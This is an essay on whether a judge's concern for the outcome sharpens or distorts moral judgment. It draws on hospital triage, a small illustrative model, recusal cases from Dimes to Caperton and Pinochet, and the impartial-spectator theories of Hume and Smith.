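# Whether caring about outcomes improves moral judgment or only makes it partial

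## What is being asked: stakes, concern and impartiality

Moral judgment means deciding what ought to be done, which usually requires deciding whose interests count and how much. People have long disagreed about how the person judging should feel about the outcome. One tradition, which runs from Aristotle through Adam Smith to the rules that make court judges withdraw from cases, holds that a judge with something to gain or lose will decide badly. A rival tradition holds that a judge who does not care about the people involved will fail to see what could happen to them. The dispute is difficult mainly because both views sound right. It once concerned only human judges, but it now also concerns AI systems, which may have nothing of their own to gain or lose.

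### Two patients and one bed

A hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, A and B. A physician must rank them. She is the judge here, a term this report uses for anyone who has to decide between other people's claims. A may be her brother. She may have no tie to either patient but care what happens to both. Or she may have no tie to either and not care who lives.

If A is her brother, the physician has a *stake in the outcome*, meaning she stands to gain or lose something depending on the decision. She does well if A gets the bed, whether or not he should have it. A physician who is owed money by A also has a stake in the outcome, even if she doesn't otherwise care about him. A *stake in being right* is something the judge stands to lose by deciding wrongly, whichever side wins. If the hospital audits every ranking and suspends physicians who get them wrong, the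 physician does well when her verdict matches the facts, and swapping the patients' names changes nothing for her.

In practice, a stake in being right can unintentionally become a stake in the outcome. If only A's family is likely to complain, the physician will face consequences for an error against A but not for one against B, which gives her a personal reason to favor A.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between motives. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people who want to be accurate rely more on the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion rely more on those they consider most likely to produce it. If that is right, asking whether a judge "has something at stake" is not much use without also asking whether the stake is in being accurate or in reaching a particular conclusion.

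*Concern* is the everyday attitude of minding what happens to someone. *Caring* is narrower and means a lasting commitment of the will to something the person treats as important and identifies with. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) gave the word this sense in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*. A judge is *disinterested* if they have no stake in the outcome and *indifferent* if they have no concern for anyone affected.

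English speakers easily confuse these last two, partly because the words have changed meaning. According to Merriam-Webster's *disinterested*, "disinterested" meant "not interested" when it entered the language in the 17th century, and "uninterested" meant "not biased". The two have since nearly swapped meanings, though people still use "disinterested" both ways. In an older dictionary entry on Wordnik, a disinterested person may well concern himself with other people's affairs, provided he does so without regard to his own benefit. In an example from the article *Frankfurt and Romantic Love*, someone gives money to a homeless woman because her suffering matters to the giver, who gains nothing by it and may forget her afterwards. The giver is disinterested but not indifferent.

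Love is harder to classify because, on Frankfurt's account, a lover benefits when the beloved flourishes and suffers when the beloved is harmed. A physician who loves A therefore has a stake in the outcome simply by loving him. Much of the disagreement between the two traditions is about whether concern can be strong enough to sharpen judgment without bringing a stake with it.

An *impartial* judge gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever holds them, while a *partial* judge gives some people's interests more weight because of her tie to them. Philosophers often use a weaker notion of impartiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial towards a group in a given respect if her actions in that respect don't depend on which members benefit or suffer. This definition is useful because it requires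 us to specify the group and the respect. For example, a professor on a hiring committee can be impartial among her five children in the care she gives them and among the candidates in assessing their merit, while caring far more for her own children than for anyone else's. The definition's weakness as a standard for judges is that a coin toss satisfies it. The same entry points out that a father who has promised an heirloom to one of his two sons cannot fairly toss a coin to decide who gets it, because the toss ignores the promise. The first definition is stronger because it requires the judge to give weight to the interests of the people involved.

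Philosophers have also imagined judges who meet the standard perfectly. Adam Smith's *impartial spectator* is an informed, sympathetic onlooker with no part in the matter, whose reaction sets the standard of right conduct. Roderick Firth's *ideal observer* is an imagined being whose reactions define what is right. Courts have no such judges, so they rely on *recusal*, a judge's withdrawal from a case because of a stake or an appearance of bias. The American Medical Association (AMA) gives US physicians similar ethical guidance. Its *Fair access to limited critical care resources* restricts the treatment of relatives to short-term, minor problems and to emergencies or isolated settings where no other qualified physician is available.

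### How concern might help or hurt

Concern might help the physician notice harms. B says little and winces when a nurse turns him, and a physician who cares is more likely to ask why. Concern might also help her weigh the harms she notices, since two physicians can both read "may lose speech" on a chart while only one grasps how great a loss that would be. And it might lead her to make more effort, such as reading the second scan and calling the previous hospital, even when a quick guess would end her shift sooner.

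Some philosophers have made a stronger claim, that without an interest in the result nobody would judge at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Iris Marion Young's argument that nobody has a motive to make moral judgments unless she has "a particular and passionate interest in the outcome", and Richard Brandt's doubt that a purely disinterested being would support any moral system. These arguments seem to show only that a judge needs some reason to judge. Concern for both patients is such a reason, and so is a stake in being right, and neither involves wanting A to win. Young's phrase does not distinguish caring how things turn out from wanting them to turn out one way. She also argued that people in different social positions cannot fully enter into one another's point of view, which is a greater difficulty for those who think concern improves judgment. If she is right, a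 physician might care equally about A and B and still notice more of what happens to the one who resembles her.

On the other side, concern for one party might lead to self-serving inference, in which the judge reasons her way to the conclusion she wants. Kunda found considerable evidence that people lean towards conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. This suggests that a sister would rank her brother first when the two patients' charts are close, and much less often when he is plainly in less danger. Unequal weighting is a separate fault that requires no bad reasoning. The sister may see both patients' prospects accurately but count her brother's for more. Selective attention comes before either fault, when she decides which facts to look for. Sarah Stroud, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that people put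 more energy into defeating or minimising bad news about a friend than about a stranger. Stroud and Simon Keller both think that good friends ought to do this. They may be right about friendship, but someone who does this is poorly suited to ranking patients.

Taking trouble over a person's case is much the same as giving it selective attention. If a physician spends an extra hour on patient A's chart, she is being diligent toward A, but patient B could fairly call it bias. A close tie to a patient also doesn't reliably lead a physician to spend that extra hour. The AMA warns that a physician who treats a relative may become less thorough as well as less objective, and may attempt treatment beyond her training.

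Hospital policy guards against partiality even when a doctor has no family or financial tie to the patient. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), written with the COVID-19 pandemic in mind, has a separate triage team rank patients instead of the doctors treating them. The stated reasons are to promote objectivity, avoid conflicts of commitments and spare clinicians moral distress. An earlier AMA rule, *Opinion 2.03*, says that the treating physician must remain the patient's advocate and so should not make allocation decisions. Under both policies, then, concern for one of the patients is enough to disqualify a doctor from these decisions. Neither document recommends indifference. The Pittsburgh triage officer is to be a physician with established expertise in managing critically ill patients, and the team is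 trained to avoid implicit bias and respect disability rights.

### Reliability and standing

People may object to a sister ranking her brother because they think she will get it wrong, or because she shouldn't be the one to decide, whether or not she is right. The first objection is about *reliability*, which is how often a judge's verdicts are correct. The second is about *standing*, which is a judge's entitlement to have the verdict heeded. Standing may depend on more than reliability.

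Suppose the sister, an outstanding clinician, would rank patients correctly 95 times in 100 even when a relative is among them, and the only other physician on duty would manage 85. B's family could know both figures and still reasonably object to the sister, because they have to live with a decision made by someone who wanted it to go against them. The argument that caring judges see more concerns their reliability, so it is no reason to reject a rule based on their standing to decide. Recusal rules, which cover even the appearance of bias, are based at least partly on standing.

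Much of what hospitals do to make triage acceptable concerns the standing of the people who decide. At Pittsburgh, department heads nominate the triage officers, senior officials approve them, and the officers may not apply principles or beliefs from outside the policy. This presumably holds even when an officer's own principles would give a better answer. The AMA's *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* requires physicians to explain the policy to the patients who lose out and to the public, though an explanation given afterwards does not make the ranking more accurate.

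The same two questions, reliability and standing, are also separate for AI, since a system could judge reliably and still lack the standing to judge. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes AI in the role of impartial arbiter as a promising way to avoid human bias, which is a hope about reliability. It also treats the public's reactions as judgments about whether AI's authority is legitimate, which is a question of standing.

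### A small model

I have invented some numbers to illustrate how these pieces fit together. Suppose the harm of going without the bed is 60 for patient A and 80 for patient B, so B ought to have it. The judge has no direct access to these figures. She registers only a share of each harm and gives priority to the patient whose registered harm is larger. In some hospitals she may also need a reason to act at all, for instance because opening the bed means calling in staff from home. The last column assumes she acts only if the registered harm is at least 45.

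| Judge | Share of A's harm | Share of B's harm | Registered harm, A | Registered harm, B | Ranked first | Treated, if action requires 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned for A alone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 54 | 40 | A (wrong) | A |
| Equally concerned for both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 54 | 72 | B (right) | B |
| Indifferent to both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 40 | B (right) | Neither |
| Notices unevenly, no favourite | 0.7 | 0.5 | 42 | 40 | A (wrong) | Neither |

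The ranking depends only on the ratio between the two shares. A comes first whenever the share of A's harm that the judge registers is more than four-thirds (80/60) of the share she registers of B's. The judge who is concerned for A alone has a ratio of 1.8, so she ranks A first. The indifferent judge registers only half of each harm but still gets the order right, because she misses the same proportion of both. So far, this favours the disinterested tradition.

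The level of the shares matters once the judge has to decide whether to act. At 0.5, the indifferent judge registers 40 for B, below the threshold of 45, so she helps neither patient. With equal shares, she would need to register a little over 56% of the harm before she treated B. If treatment removes the whole harm, the partial judge prevents 60 units and the indifferent judge prevents none. Without the threshold, the indifferent judge prevents 80 and the partial judge still prevents 60. Which judge is worse therefore depends on what happens when nobody feels strongly enough to act, which arguments about impartiality tend not to address.

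The judge who notices some interests more than others is not partial, since she has no tie to A, but she is not impartial either, since she would not give equal interests equal weight. A formula has no personal ties, but it can have the same fault. The SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing, was a common basis for triage plans before the pandemic. The University of Pittsburgh document cites evidence that in COVID-19 the score was poor at separating patients who would survive from those who would die, and that it was miscalibrated for Black patients in ways that would unfairly disadvantage them. Existing risk scores overestimated Black patients' mortality relative to white patients', so a rule that favours likely survivors would give Black patients lower priority than it should. A planning template from ASPR TRACIE, a US government resource on health emergencies,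 likewise calls SOFA inappropriate as a primary means of allocating scarce resources. Pittsburgh's remedy was a better-calibrated score, together with a correction for patients from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Concern at the bedside would not have corrected the score, though checking it may have required some concern.

The model leaves out a good deal, including standing. It uses a single share for both noticing and weighing, so B's 0.5 could mean that the judge missed half of his harm or that she saw all of it and discounted it, and those faults need different corrections. The shares are fixed, whereas a judge who makes an effort would raise them as she considered the case. They also cannot exceed 1, although a frightened sister may well see more danger to her brother than there is.

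There is also no term for a stake. If one is added, a judge with equal shares of 0.9 who would suffer a private loss worth 20 if A went without the bed reaches a total of 74 for A (54 plus 20) and 72 for B. She puts the wrong patient first, even though she has noticed nearly everything and weighed both patients' harms alike.

The largest assumption is that the harms to A and B can be measured on one scale. The AMA lists change in quality of life among its criteria for allocation. The University of Pittsburgh policy excludes quality of life, on the ground that there is no widely accepted and feasible way to measure it without unfairly disadvantaging people with disabilities. The policy also disregards long-term life expectancy so that, other things being equal, a patient likely to live 3 more years ranks equally with one likely to live 30. Two careful bodies could therefore disagree about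 the 60 and the 80, whether or not the judge cares about the outcome.

John Taurek's objection goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that the goods of different people add up to a meaningful total, and concluded that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin. This objection does not affect the case of A and B, which requires only a comparison between one person's harm and another's. It would apply if the same treatment could save both A and a third patient facing a harm of 50. A judge who saw everything would then compare their combined harm of 110 with B's 80, and Taurek would deny that the 110 measured anything.

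## Why judges with a stake must step aside, from Aristotle to today

The idea that people should not judge their own cases is far older than the courts that now enforce it. Its defenders have mainly argued that people judge badly when they have something to gain, and that their opponents have no reason to accept the verdict even when it is correct. Lawyers have never fully settled which reason justifies recusal, and the answer matters for a judge who cares about the people in front of her.

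### The philosophers' reasons

Aristotle gave the first reason in the *Politics*, in the 4th century BC. In the translation at the Internet Classics Archive, he writes that "most people are bad judges in their own case". His example is a quarrel between rich and poor over who should hold power. Both agree that equals deserve equal shares, but they disagree about who is equal. The rich conclude from their greater wealth that they are superior in everything, while the poor conclude from being equally free-born that they are equal in everything. Both sides may be sincere, and each overrates a real consideration in its favor.

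Aristotle returns to the subject when he sets out the case for being ruled by laws instead of by the best man. Supporters of law point out that doctors who fall ill call in other doctors, because their feelings might distort their view of their own condition. A sick doctor has a strong stake in being right, since a wrong diagnosis could kill him. But he also hopes that his illness is harmless, and wanting to be right does not remove that hope. The supporters of law conclude that people who seek justice should seek something neutral, and that law is neutral because it has no passions. Aristotle also reports the reply that laws are stated only in general terms, so an individual can deliberate better about a particular case.

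Thomas Hobbes relied less on the claim that people judge their own cases badly. In "Of Other Laws of Nature," a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition), he argues that people in a dispute must submit to an arbitrator if they want peace. Nobody is fit to arbitrate his own cause, he says, because we presume that everyone acts for his own benefit. His second argument concerns only who has standing to judge, so it applies even to someone who is fit. Equity gives both parties the same benefit, so if one may be the judge, the other may be too, and the dispute remains unresolved.

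Hobbes extended the rule to third parties. He wrote that an arbitrator who would get more "profit, or honour, or pleasure" from one side's victory than from the other's has taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one, and nobody is obliged to trust him. Because pleasure counts, a judge with no money at stake can still be compromised by wanting one side to win. But a judge who would be equally glad whichever side won has taken no bribe, since Hobbes's test is whether the judge gains more from one victory than the other.

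The English philosopher John Locke, in *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), accepted that self-love makes people partial "to themselves and their friends" and that passion and revenge lead them to punish others too harshly. He agreed that government was the remedy, but objected that absolute monarchs are only men too, and judge their own cases without anyone having the right to question them. His argument covers friends and enemies as well as oneself, whereas the courts began with a narrower rule, mostly about money.

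### Fines, shares and a village mayor

The censors of the College of Physicians fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine in London without the College's licence. The College was entitled to half of such fines. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the censors were acting as judges, officers and parties at once. He also suggested that the common law could override an Act of Parliament that was against common right and reason. Lawyers still argue about how far he meant it.

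*Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) concerned the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, who had affirmed an order in favour of a canal company while owning several thousand pounds' worth of its shares. The other side did not know about the shares, and he had forgotten them himself. According to the House of Lords in *In re Pinochet* (1999), the Lords in *Dimes* set his order aside without asking whether a reasonable person would think him biased. Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree", but that judges must avoid even the appearance of such an influence. The Lords then considered the dispute themselves and decided it the same way.

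*Tumey v Ohio* (1927) involved a much smaller sum but a much stronger temptation. A village mayor tried people accused of possessing alcohol, without a jury. According to the US Supreme Court's later summary in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009, on Justia), he received extra pay for judging, which came out of the fines, so he earned it only when he convicted. Other money from the fines went to the village. The Court accepted that many mayors would not let $12 in costs affect their judgment. It still ruled against the arrangement, because due process forbids any procedure offering a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to tilt the balance against the defendant. The test is therefore whether the position could tempt a typical judge, regardless of whether it influenced this mayor.

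Later courts applied the test to judges who gained nothing personally. In *Ward v Monroeville* (1972), the fines went only to the town, but the mayor was responsible for the town's finances and might have wanted to keep the money coming in. In *In re Murchison* (1955), a Michigan judge had questioned two witnesses in secret, charged one with perjury and the other with contempt, and then tried and convicted both. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions because someone who had taken part in the accusation could not be wholly disinterested in the result. A judge in that position may well want to be proved right, and only a conviction would do that, so he has a stake in the outcome.

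### Lord Hoffmann and Amnesty International

In October 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former head of state, who was in Britain for medical treatment. Spain wanted to try him for torture, hostage-taking and murder. A lower court held that he was immune as a former head of state, and the case went to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The human rights organisation Amnesty International got permission to intervene and argued against immunity. On 25 November the Lords ruled against Pinochet by three to two, with Lord Hoffmann in the majority.

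Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Hoffmann chaired Amnesty International Charity Limited, a company that commissioned and funded the charitable part of Amnesty's work. He was unpaid, was not a member of Amnesty, had no part in its policy and had not been consulted about the intervention. Amnesty International (1998) protested that his role had long been public knowledge and that Pinochet's supporters were trying to divert attention. His wife had also worked for Amnesty since 1977, in administrative jobs. Pinochet's solicitors had given £1,000 to an Amnesty building appeal that Hoffmann helped to organise.

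Five other Law Lords set the ruling aside, although nobody alleged that Hoffmann was actually biased. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the fullest reasons, explained that a judge who is a party to a case, or has a financial interest in it, must withdraw without any inquiry into whether he is likely to be biased. For other ties, such as friendship with a party, a court asks whether the tie gives grounds for suspicion. Before this case, the only interests that automatically disqualified a judge were in money or property, and the Lords had to decide whether to add an interest in promoting a cause.

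Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that Amnesty had in practice become a party to the appeal. Hoffmann was not himself a party, but his charity shared Amnesty's interest in Pinochet having no immunity, since one of its stated objects was to bring about the abolition of torture. Money had been the usual ground for disqualification only because most civil cases are about money. Where a case is about a cause, a judge who promotes that cause in the same organisation as one of the parties is also judging his own case.

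He tried to keep the ruling narrow by basing it on three facts. Amnesty was a party, it had joined the case to argue for a particular result, and Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity that shared its aims. Without such facts, judges could still hear cases that involved charities they supported. Under this rule, a physician who chairs a charity for patients with B's disease could probably still rank A and B, unless the charity had come to the hospital to argue for B.

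Lord Goff added that his conclusion was "in no way dependent" on Hoffmann's holding any view about extradition. A director's position commits him to his charity's objects, and that was enough to disqualify Hoffmann. The rule is therefore a poor measure of how much a judge cares. It would exclude a director who had joined the board to improve his CV, but presumably not a judge who had been privately appalled by Pinochet for years and had joined nothing. The rule's advantage is that it is easy to check, since anyone can look up a list of directors.

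Lord Hutton came closer to treating the judge's attitude as the problem. He thought a judge's strong commitment to "some cause or belief" could shake public confidence as much as a small shareholding. He cited an 1893 case about a magistrate who belonged to a religious council that opposed the renewal of licences. The council sent a solicitor to oppose one licence, and the magistrate helped to refuse it. The court held that he was disqualified, even though it found that he had acted from excellent motives.

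Seven different judges reheard the Pinochet appeal. In March 1999 they too denied him immunity, by six to one, though on far fewer charges.

### A $3 million election

*Caperton v Massey* began when a West Virginia jury awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against the coal company A. T. Massey. Before the appeal, the state held an election for a seat on its highest court. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, supported a lawyer named Brent Benjamin against the sitting judge. He gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to Benjamin's campaign and almost $2.5 million to a group that backed Benjamin, and he spent just over $500,000 directly. The total of about $3 million was three times what Benjamin's own committee spent. Benjamin won by 382,036 votes to 334,301. He then refused three times to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a three-to-two majority that threw out the award.

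The US Supreme Court ruled by five to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn. Benjamin had searched his own motives and found himself impartial, and Justice Anthony Kennedy did not question that finding. But Kennedy reasoned that the test has to be objective, because judges can misread their motives and nobody else can check them. He wrote that a serious risk of bias arises when someone with a personal stake in a case has had "a significant and disproportionate influence" in putting the judge on it while the case was pending or imminent. He compared choosing the judge in one's own case to being the judge in it. To assess that influence, he said, courts should compare the contribution with the other money in the election and consider its apparent effect on the result.

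Benjamin had no shares in Massey and no fee that depended on the verdict. Caperton's lawyers argued that he would feel a debt of gratitude, which is a tie to a person. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought that courts could not measure gratitude. He listed 40 questions that the majority had left open, including how much money is too much, how long gratitude lasts, and whether a judge also owes a "debt of hostility" to people who spent money against him. He pointed out that Benjamin had no control over the spending beyond the $1,000, and that a group on the other side had spent about $2 million. He expected many accusations of bias, which would do more damage to public confidence than a single judge's failure to withdraw. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the ruling would strengthen the public's impression that litigation is a game.

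Roberts was right that the test is vague. But a rule limited to financial interests would have let Benjamin hear the case, even though most people would probably worry more about Blankenship's $3 million than about Lord Cottenham's forgotten shares. When the case returned to West Virginia, the state court threw out the award a third time, four to one, without Benjamin.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

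Most American recusal disputes are resolved without deciding a constitutional question. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 455(a), requires judges to withdraw whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". Section 455(b) lists specific grounds, including personal bias towards a party, earlier work as a lawyer in the same matter, and a financial interest, however small, held by the judge, a spouse or a minor child living at home. It also covers judges who are directors of a party or whose close relatives are involved in the case. The parties can waive an objection under 455(a) after full disclosure, but not one under 455(b). The Supreme Court adopted its own code of conduct in November 2023, which left each justice to decide whether to withdraw.

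Since *Porter v Magill* (2001), English courts have asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer who knew the facts would see a real possibility that the judge was biased. In the House of Lords case *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), Lord Hope described this fictional observer as someone who reserves judgment until she understands both sides, reads the text of an article as well as the headline, and is neither unduly suspicious nor complacent. A judge who is a party to the case or has a financial interest in it is still disqualified automatically, but the parties can waive this disqualification, unlike the grounds in 455(b).

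Several recent English cases concern judges' attachment to their own rulings or their handling of a case. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Ladybill v Sheffield Mags* (2025) describes a district judge who had made strongly adverse findings against a company, Emeraldshaw. Ladybill, which was due to appear before him in another case, accepted that those findings were no ground for recusal. But when Emeraldshaw challenged the ruling, the judge added a page of commentary to the court's formal response, and he later refused to withdraw from Ladybill's case. According to Local Government Lawyer's *District judge recused from business rates case*, Mr Justice Turner held that the commentary and some of the judge's remarks about recusal met the test for apparent bias. He said it is only human nature to have mixed emotions when someone challenges your decision.

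Courts also protect judges from parties who simply dislike the result. Solicitors Journal's *D (A Child) (Recusal)* describes a family case in which the Court of Appeal set aside an irregular recusal in 2025 because the mother's complaints were really about the judge's findings on the evidence. But Legal Futures' *Apparent bias in judge's conduct of barrister's claim against chambers* (2026) reports that the Employment Appeal Tribunal found apparent bias in how a judge managed a barrister's discrimination claim.

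### Convictions and group membership

If caring about justice counted as a stake in a case, every decent judge would have to step aside. Courts have therefore had to distinguish having a stake from holding strong beliefs and from belonging to a group that the case affects.

In 1972, Justice William Rehnquist refused to withdraw from *Laird v Tatum*, a case about army surveillance of civilians, although he had spoken publicly about the law in question before joining the Court. He argued that if a new justice's mind were completely blank on constitutional questions, that would suggest he was unqualified rather than unbiased.

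In 1974, a construction union asked Leon Higginbotham, a Black federal judge in Philadelphia, to withdraw from a race discrimination case against it after he gave a speech to an association of Black historians. The union argued that he had identified himself with the cause of Black Americans. Higginbotham replied that Black lawyers had argued race cases before white judges for generations without asking them to withdraw for being white. If a judge's race gave him a stake in such cases, white judges would have one too.

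The same issue arose after Judge Vaughn Walker struck down Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, in 2010. He later disclosed that he was in a long-term relationship with a man. The ban's supporters argued that he might have wanted to marry and so had the same interest as the plaintiffs. Judge James Ware rejected this in 2011. He held that everyone has an interest in the fair application of the Constitution, and that it is unreasonable to presume a judge is biased because he belongs to the minority whose rights are in question. The supporters' argument had some merit, because a judge who planned to marry would have gained something specific from the ruling. But nobody had shown that Walker planned to, and a straight judge who thought same-sex marriage threatened his own marriage would also have had something to lose.

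*Helow* tested how far *Pinochet* extended. A Palestinian asylum seeker objected to Lady Cosgrove, a Scottish judge who belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers. The association's journal had published fervently pro-Israeli articles. The Lords held that membership was not enough, because members disagreed with one another and Cosgrove had never endorsed the articles. Lord Hope said he would have found apparent bias if she had endorsed them. Lord Walker agreed with the result, but less readily, because joining an association is not the same as buying a newspaper. In *Pinochet*, membership of Amnesty alone would have disqualified Hoffmann, because Amnesty was a party to the appeal.

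These distinctions are workable, but they don't closely match what influences judges. For example, US appeals judges with daughters appear to vote somewhat differently in cases about gender, but no recusal rule covers having a daughter.

### When every judge has a stake

When every available judge has a stake in a case, the rule of necessity lets one of them decide it, because otherwise nobody could. In *United States v Will* (1980), federal judges sued over laws that stopped their pay rises. Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had a financial interest in the result. The Court traced the rule back to an English case of 1430, held that section 455 had not abolished it, and found for the judges on two of the four years in dispute.

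The rule of necessity suggests that someone with a stake can still judge but is a worse choice than someone without one, so the stake is no reason to step aside when nobody else is available. If the physician is the only doctor for miles, she should be the one to rank her brother against B. B's family could still wish for another doctor, but they could hardly prefer that nobody be treated.

### The 2009 dispute over empathy

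When Justice David Souter announced his retirement in May 2009, President Barack Obama said he wanted a successor with empathy, by which he meant understanding and identifying with people's hopes and struggles. He had made a similar argument as a senator in 2005, when he voted against confirming John Roberts. He said legal materials settle about 95 per cent of the Supreme Court's cases, and in the rest the result depends partly on what is in the judge's heart.

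When Obama nominated Sonia Sotomayor, her critics seized on a 2001 lecture in which she said she hoped a wise Latina woman would, more often than not, reach a better conclusion than a white man who had not lived that life. At her hearings, Senator Jeff Sessions argued that empathy for one party is always prejudice against the other. Sotomayor herself rejected Obama's view, telling senators that the law, not the heart, compels conclusions in cases. The Senate confirmed her by 68 votes to 31.

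Sessions was right about a judge who empathises with only one party, like the one in the small model who was concerned only for A. But "always" was too strong, because his claim doesn't hold for a judge who empathises with both parties. It also assumes that the judge starts out impartial. If she already understands a company director's worries better than a tenant's, extra empathy for the tenant would make her more impartial. The case made by Obama's supporters also had a weakness. Obama tended to illustrate empathy with young mothers, the poor and other vulnerable people, and seldom with their opponents. A judge who followed his examples instead of the definition might favour those groups.

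### Accuracy or public confidence

Both reasons for recusal appear in the cases. *Tumey* and *Caperton* are mostly about reliability, since the test in both is whether the average judge in that position would be tempted. *Dimes* and *Pinochet* are mostly about confidence. In *Dimes*, *Pinochet* and *Caperton*, the judges who reconsidered the case came to broadly the same result. The original judges may still have been biased, because a biased judge can be right by luck. But the cases show that courts will set a judgment aside without first deciding that it was wrong.

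Reliability alone cannot explain why owning a single share disqualifies an American judge when a fierce hatred of fraud does not. Public confidence is also a doubtful explanation. Caperton submitted a poll in which over 67 per cent of West Virginians doubted that Benjamin would be fair, but Benjamin dismissed it as a push poll, designed to produce that answer, and Kennedy did not rest his decision on it. English courts use the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who is better informed than most of the public. Roberts and Scalia may also be right that recusal fights reduce confidence, though neither offered much evidence. Hobbes's reason seems to fit the cases better than reliability or public confidence, since it explains why the losing side can reject a judge who has made no mistake.

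Suppose the physician cares equally about A and B. If recusal is meant to keep judgments reliable, she should stay if her concern helps her notice more, since it gives her no reason to favour either patient. If recusal is meant to protect confidence, much depends on what other people see, and B's family may see any time she spends on A as partiality. She passes Hobbes's test because neither patient's success would please her more than the other's.

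Even a physician with equal concern for both patients will want B to have the bed once she learns that B would suffer more without it. If that preference counted as a stake, caring judges would have to withdraw as soon as they understood a case. In a 2025 judgment published by the National Archives, the English Court of Appeal describes predetermination as reaching a final conclusion before having all the relevant evidence and arguments. A preference that the physician forms from the charts and would give up if they changed is instead part of judging, unlike a preference for a brother, which she would keep whatever the charts showed.

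## Hume, Smith and Firth on the uninvolved observer, 1739 to 1955

Someone judging her own behaviour or a friend's has a stake in the answer and, unlike a court, cannot hand the case to a different judge. The Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith asked how she could set her own position aside, and both answered that she should imagine how the matter would look to someone with no part in it. Two centuries later, the American philosopher Roderick Firth defined right and wrong by the reactions of such an onlooker. None of the three recommended a cold judge, though it is easy to read them that way. Hume and Smith wanted a judge who had no stake in the matter but still felt for the people involved, and even Firth, who came closest to recommending a cold one, did not rule that feeling out.

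### Hume's correction for distance

Hume thought that moral judgments come from feeling. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he traces approval to sympathy, the passing of feelings from one person to another, which he compares to motion spreading between strings tuned alike. He says that if he had to watch an operation, the laying out of the bandages and the heating of the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon began. In his view, we approve of a generous person because we imagine the people she helps and share their pleasure, and a stranger's happiness affects us only through this kind of sympathy.

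Hume raises an objection to his own theory that moral esteem comes from sympathy. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners, so if the theory were right, our esteem should weaken with distance too. Yet we esteem the same good qualities equally in China and in England.

Hume answers that we correct for distance. A master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, who helped to kill Julius Caesar and whom he knows only from history. But he doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus far more if he were equally close to him. Similarly, a beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody thinks it has become less beautiful. Hume calls this taking up "steady and general points of view". From there we consider how a person's character affects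 him and whoever deals with him, and we leave out what we ourselves gain or lose by it.

Hobbes wanted an arbitrator whom both sides of a dispute could accept, but Hume wanted a viewpoint they could share, for a practical reason. People who judged only from their own positions would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their circumstances changed. According to Hume, the only interests that look the same to every spectator are those of the person being judged and the people around him.

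In the small model, the physician who is concerned for A alone registers 54 of his harm and 40 of B's. Under Hume's correction, she asks what she would register if she stood as close to B as she does to A. She would register 72 (0.9 of 80), so B comes first. She doesn't have to feel B's harm that strongly, but she can only work out the figure because she knows what it is like to care about someone, and a judge who had never cared about anyone would have no concern to correct.

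Hume did not expect feelings to follow the correction reliably, and he admits that we sometimes correct only our language. People seldom love what is far away, and seldom forgive someone who opposes their interests, even when the opposition is justified. Sympathy can also affect our judgment without being strong enough to change what we do. A badly designed house may displease Hume on its owner's behalf, though he would not give a shilling towards rebuilding it. The general point of view can therefore put A and B in the right order without moving the judge enough to call in staff from home. It can also work even for someone with a strong stake, since people can admire the strength of an enemy city's fortifications while wishing them destroyed.

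Hume also saw a danger in sympathising only with the parties to a case. He pointed out that judges often take from a poor man to give to a rich one. In a single case, humane feeling would oppose the laws of justice as often as it supported them, and the benefit of those laws comes from the whole system of rules. A judge who felt as much for the landlord as for the tenant could still decide wrongly, because that sympathy leaves out everyone else who relies on the law of leases.

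### Smith's spectator, step by step

Smith opens *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by claiming that even very selfish people have something in their nature that makes other people's happiness necessary to them, although they get nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it. Such people are disinterested but not indifferent. Smith often calls his spectator "indifferent", but in an older sense of the word, meaning that the spectator favours neither side.

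Smith's account starts with imagination. He says we cannot perceive what another person feels, even if he is our own brother on the rack, so we have to imagine ourselves in his situation and feel a fainter version of what we would feel there. Because we respond more to the situation than to the person's expression, we can feel things he does not, such as embarrassment for a man too rude to notice his own rudeness. We can also imagine more suffering than the other person feels. A mother listening to her sick baby adds her own sense of its helplessness and her fears for the future to whatever the baby suffers.

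The spectator next compares feelings. Suppose that A's sister shouts at a nurse because a scan is two minutes late. The spectator imagines being in her place and finds that he shares her fear but not her anger. To that extent he judges her anger improper, meaning out of proportion to its cause. If he had shared her anger, he would have approved of it, because for Smith noticing the match and approving are the same thing. An onlooker's feeling is always fainter than the original, so both have to adjust. The sister lowers her anger to a level that others can share, and the spectator tries to imagine her situation in more detail. Smith thought they would never feel exactly alike but could come close enough for harmony.

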